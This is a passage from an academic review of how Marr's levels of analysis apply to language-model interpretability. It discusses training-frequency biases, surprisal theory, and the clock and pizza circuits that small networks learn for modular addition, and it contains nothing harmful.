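McCoy and colleagues take both the improvement and the remaining effect as support for their approach, since OpenAI trained o1 to reason and probably also to predict text. They conclude that an analysis must consider every kind of training a model has had. This is sensible, but it makes the approach harder to refute, because OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training and an account that includes both kinds of training could also have fit a larger or smaller effect.

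In studies from 2026, newer models did much better on similar tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on ciphers that shift each letter by 1 to 25 places. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting decoded 98.4% of the words, compared with about 80% for the older GPT-4o. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with extensive reasoning, and two Claude models were right every time in both conditions. Neither study can settle whether the effect has disappeared, because *Strategy-Induct* used only common letter sequences and the counting study did not compare common answers with rare ones.

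Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, looked for a related bias in small Gemma and Llama models. They gave the models random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them, so that no shift was more plausible than another. Each model still chose some shifts more often than others, and the preferred shifts differed between models. Cheng and colleagues use these preferences to infer a *prior*, the P(answer) in the formula above. They stress that the prior summarises behaviour and need not exist inside the model, so they make no claim about the algorithm.

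Nobody seems to have published the original comparison for the strongest models of 2026. If those models get nearly every answer right, accuracy alone would not reveal the effect, but the amount of reasoning they write might. o1-preview scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, a rare one, but it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare task.

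### When the computational level shrinks to behaviour

Interpretability researchers often use Marr's computational level to mean whatever they can observe from outside a system, leaving out his question of why the system computes what it does. He et al. label the level "computation/behavior", although they also say that researchers should ask why a system solves the problems it does. Jumelet uses the levels to sort methods, placing behavioural tests at the computational level, probes at the algorithmic level and mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level.

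Passing a behavioural test does not show which capacity produced the result. A horse classifier, for example, relied on a source tag. Vilas and colleagues therefore insist on defining the capacity separately and then testing for it.

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, make a similar complaint about the psychology of reading. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. In bits, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. According to Surprisal Theory, words with higher surprisal take more effort to read. Researchers now usually get the probabilities from language models and check how well they fit people's reading times. They often describe the theory as a computational-level account.

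Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa. The probabilities that GPT-2 and Pythia gave to people's completions of unfinished sentences were strongly correlated (0.92). But when the researchers converted the activations at earlier layers into next-word predictions, the models looked quite different. For a sentence about the ecosystem of Easter Island, an early layer of Pythia produced strings of brackets and other punctuation, while an early layer of GPT-2 produced common words such as "the".

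These differences do not refute a computational-level theory, since Marr expected different algorithms to compute the same function. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a theory must identify properties of the function that hold whichever algorithm computes it, and that a good fit to reading times does not supply them. An error in a popular set of reading data supports their argument. The original release misaligned reading times and words by one position, yet surprisal still fitted the data well. This may be partly because difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next. Even so, a good fit was evidently possible without the right account of which word caused the effort.

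The same argument applies to a language model's test scores. Ku and colleagues improve on a list of scores by explaining the errors, but their explanation differs from Marr's. They use the training objective to explain how a model came to favour common answers, whereas Marr wanted to know why a computation suits the setting in which the system works. Favouring common sentences helps a model predict text but is a fault when it decodes ciphers. Similarly, if many people write down the same false belief, a good predictor of text should repeat it, but someone asking a chatbot a factual question wants the truth.

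For subject-verb agreement, the two kinds of reason coincide, because English requires the verb to match its subject and most training text follows this rule. A simpler rule, matching the nearest noun, gives the same verb in many sentences but wrongly gives a singular verb after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can investigate why a model learns one rule and not the other by changing its training text. For each of a range of grammatical constructions, Jumelet and his collaborators removed sentences containing the construction from the training text, trained new models on the rest, and tested them on the missing construction. They conclude that language models can learn some rules of grammar from indirect evidence.

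## Testing the levels on networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition wraps round, as the hours do on a clock face. Nine hours after 5 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. Interpretability researchers often train small networks on this task because they can check every possible input and inspect every weight. It is also a good test of Marr's scheme, because researchers agree on what these networks compute but have disagreed for years about how. (Marr's question of why has little bearing here, since the researchers set the task as an exercise.)

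### The clock and the pizza

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that first memorised their training examples and only later began to answer new ones correctly. They found that the trained networks represent numbers as points on a circle and add them by rotation. With 12 numbers, for example, each step is 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, so the answer is 2. This circuit later became known as the *clock*.

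The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with standard identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 150° and 270°, the first gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5 and the second gives (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87, the coordinates of 60°. The network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, and Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to attention. The networks used several frequencies at once. At frequency 2, for example, each step is twice as large, so the numbers go round the circle twice. Nanda and colleagues supported their account by analysing the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies to see what happened. The circuit began to form before the sudden improvement on new examples, so the network's answers alone would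 not have revealed it.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second circuit. They varied how freely a transformer could set its attention. At one extreme, attention was uniform and could only average the two inputs. For 5 and 9, the average of the points at 150° and 270° is at 210°, 0.5 from the centre. The rest of the network in effect doubles the angle, giving 420°, or 60°, which is again 2. This doubling is needed because pairs with the same sum can average to opposite directions. For example, 11 + 3 also makes 2, but its average is at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices, like a *pizza*.

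The distance between the inputs matters more in a pizza than in a clock. A clock places 1 + 1 and 5 + 9 at the same point. A pizza places the average for 1 + 1 at the edge of the disc, twice as far from the centre as the average for 5 + 9. It therefore gives the answer 2 more strongly for 1 + 1. If the inputs are exactly opposite, such as 4 and 10, the average is at the centre and has no direction. Using several frequencies reduces this problem. Modulo 59, for example, two numbers 29 apart are almost opposite at frequency 1 but almost together at frequency 2.

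Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the circuits apart. A network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. To compute their first measure, *distance irrelevance*, they grouped input pairs by distance, averaged how much the correct answer's score varied within each group, and divided that average by the variation over all pairs. A value near 1 suggests a clock, and a value near 0 suggests a pizza. Their second measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input's representation. A pizza uses only the sum of the two representations, so the responses should match.

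Small changes to the settings or starting weights could change which of the two circuits a network learned, and some networks seemed to learn more than one solution in parallel. Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same data can learn "qualitatively different algorithms".

### A procedure that both circuits share

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two circuits are versions of one procedure. They trained transformers with both kinds of attention and multilayer networks without attention, using one to four layers and many settings.

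They compare the procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits modular addition into smaller problems when the modulus has suitable factors. For example, 12 = 3 × 4, so one can find 5 + 9 modulo 12 from remainders after division by 3 and 4. Dividing 5 and 9 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, so the answer must leave 2, which makes it 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 1 and 1, so the answer must again leave 2, which makes it 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

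A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but the networks do something similar with frequencies. At frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 2 on the circle are 1 and 3. At frequency 6, numbers 10 apart are neighbours, because 6 × 10 is one more than 59, so the nearest neighbours of 2 are 51 and 12. Each frequency gives high scores to the correct answer and its neighbours, but only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*.

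They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. In their model, each frequency f adds cos(2πf(k − c)/n) to the score of answer k, where c is the correct answer and n is the modulus. The correct answer gets 1 from every frequency. At frequency 1 with n = 59, the next number gets 0.994, so a network with only this frequency could find the answer but would have almost no margin. Frequency 6 gives the same wrong answer 0.80, which widens the gap. If a network has m random frequencies, the correct answer will beat every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ when

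m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score when the modulus is 59, and nine are enough when it is 5,900. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as did the number that the trained networks learned.

Two experiments support the account of what individual neurons do. In the networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron's input with a fitted sum of simple waves, some depending on a and others on b, without losing any test accuracy. In transformers, this worked well for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves that depended on a + b. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem has weaker support. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, as expected from the theorem, but they often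 learned only one such frequency alongside others that did not fit.

The authors also don't know why some networks use so few frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs learned all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, but adding layers or a trainable representation greatly reduced the number learned.

### One algorithm or two?

Marr defined an algorithm as consisting of representations and steps. The clock and the pizza start from the same representation of the inputs, but the clock multiplies coordinates while the pizza averages them, so they produce different intermediate points and are different algorithms by Marr's definition. McCracken and colleagues instead treat them as two ways of carrying out one "abstract algorithm", much as programmers can write the same search method with different data structures.

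These descriptions are compatible. Two cash registers might both add column by column and carry, but one might look up each pair of digits in a table while the other counts upwards. They use the same algorithm if the description covers only the columns and carrying, but different algorithms if it also covers how they add each pair of digits. Similarly, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem does not specify how a network combines its inputs at each frequency.

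In an appendix to their preprint, however, McCracken and colleagues describe the shared procedure as "computational-level (in the sense of Marr's levels)". This is a misclassification. The procedure can't be part of the problem's definition, because a table of the answers to all 144 sums modulo 12 would solve the same problem without any frequencies. The procedure also doesn't explain why a system should add. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on related tasks by an overlapping group, calls a version of the procedure "the global algorithm", which is a better fit.

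The mistake is understandable because Marr's scheme has only one level for all procedures, broad or detailed. Researchers who find a procedure more general than a circuit may assume it belongs one level up. Pillow's complaint about the number of levels is therefore partly justified here. Adding a fourth level would not help much, since someone could always describe a procedure in more or less detail. It would be simpler for authors to say which details their algorithm includes.

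A related dispute, about networks that learn to combine permutations, had a different cause. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism these networks use. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Stating the level of each claim would not have revealed this problem.

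### Did the networks ever learn a clock?

In a later reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further than McCracken's original argument and claim that the clock, though possible in theory, does not occur naturally. They took one "clock" and one "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and studied the inputs to all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these inputs, which formed the disc that supposedly marks a pizza. They found much the same pattern across hundreds of networks that they trained themselves.

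Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated Zhong's two measures. For gradient symmetricity, they used every combination of inputs and possible answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used a random sample of 100. Neither measure always separated the two kinds of network. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the "clock" networks were averaging their inputs all along, and the original disagreement was partly about a factual error that no choice of level would have corrected.

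Some of their own results complicate this conclusion. The two kinds of network still differed significantly on every measure, and gradient symmetricity separated them fairly well. Some first-layer neurons in the "clock" networks also responded to a + b, which suggests a little of the multiplication a clock needs. On Zhong's measures, both kinds were far from networks whose design forces them to add the two representations. The evidence for a shared disc is strong, but it doesn't show that every step in the two kinds of network is the same.

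The older account remains in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, says that researchers have fully worked out the algorithm for modular addition, and describes it as rotation. The paper studies modular multiplication, which had looked much messier because the networks seemed to use every frequency. It attributes this to analysing the numbers in the wrong order. If the numbers are written as powers of the same base, multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent left only a few frequencies, and the algorithm resembled the one for addition. As with Marr's Roman numerals, a poor choice of notation had hidden a simple procedure, but here the researchers had made that choice, not the network.

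### Where do circuits and features belong?

Authors who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about which level findings like these belong to. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, say that mechanistic interpretability "shines at the implementation level" and give modular addition as an example, even though they describe Nanda's achievement as working out an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place explanations of a network's internal computations at the algorithmic level or above.

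| Authors | Level of circuits and features | Their reasoning or example |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Khakzar | Algorithmic | They include both what a network represents and what it does with those representations |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Algorithmic | Implementation means multiplying by the weights, and the chips that do this |
| Zednik | Mainly algorithmic | Implementation means physical hardware |
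| Ku and colleagues | Implementation | Artificial neurons and circuits are the counterparts of those in a brain |
| Holtzman and Tan | Mainly implementation | Patterns of weights and activations carry out particular functions |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the implementation level trivial because researchers already know every weight and every multiplication. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly observes that people understand the hardware of language models very well, unlike that of brains. But this narrow definition leaves no obvious place for useful findings such as which neurons handle frequency 6. That finding describes one network's parts, and another network could use different neurons for the same procedure. A broader implementation level, which includes a network's units and weights, separates claims about its neurons from claims about the procedure. The rotation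 is algorithmic under either definition, since a person could carry it out with a protractor.

Ku and colleagues concede that these levels are less distinct in neural networks, so some explanations may span more than one. In Zhong's experiment, uniform attention is part of the network's construction, but it also determines which steps are available, since a layer that can only average can't multiply. Ku and colleagues mention earlier proposals to split the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. This would make it clearer where attention belongs, though researchers would still have to study the two together.

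### What evidence ties an algorithm to a network?

The clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a table of answers can all produce correct answers, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. After combining 5 and 9, the clock algorithm should produce a point at 60° on the edge of the circle, while the pizza algorithm should produce one at 210°, halfway to the edge. An explanation with the wrong intermediate point fails, even if it always predicts the right answer.

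Geiger and colleagues' *causal abstraction* framework adds a causal test. Researchers first match each variable in a proposed algorithm to some part of the network. They then apply activation patching to that part and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

For example, a researcher could run a network on 5 + 9 and replace the combined representation with the one from 1 + 1. In a clock, both representations are the same point, so nothing should change. In a pizza, the new point is farther from the centre, so the answer should still be 2 but its score should rise. This would be a severe test in Vilas's sense only if the researcher checks the scores, because the final answer should be the same under both algorithms.

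Even passing many such tests may not single out one algorithm. Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits or algorithms can match the same behaviour equally well. They also cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, as suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. Causal abstraction matches the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If researchers allow an arbitrarily complicated translation between the two, the translation can do much of the computing, and the wrong algorithm may appear to fit. Powerful probes have the same weakness. Requiring a simple translation helps, but then the result depends on an assumption about how networks represent information.

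Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend that researchers say which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. Disabling a circuit can show that it affects the output on the inputs tested, but not that it is the only possible explanation. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In modular addition, the problem remains even though researchers can test every input. Modulo 59, there are only 3,481 pairs, but knowing the networks' answers for all of them did not settle how the networks produced those answers.

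Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether a network's behaviour must have a single right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it has one ideal explanation, which researchers try to approximate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features and, depending on its settings, may find one broad feature or several narrower ones. Many researchers treat this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling only one of these the real mechanism. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

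Their view fits the shared procedure for modular addition, which predicts how many frequencies a network needs. The pizza account predicts which pairs of numbers will get weak scores, and researchers can use both. But not every description is acceptable. The clock and pizza accounts make conflicting predictions about the same activations, so at most one can be right about a given circuit at a given step.

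No study appears to have measured whether stating the level of a claim improves interpretability research. One could compare studies that state the level of their claims with similar studies that don't, and see which are easier to replicate or produce fewer disputes over terms. The work on modular addition provides little evidence either way, because McCracken and colleagues did not formally use Marr's levels in their main analysis. They found the levels helpful only in retrospect, for understanding why earlier researchers had disagreed.
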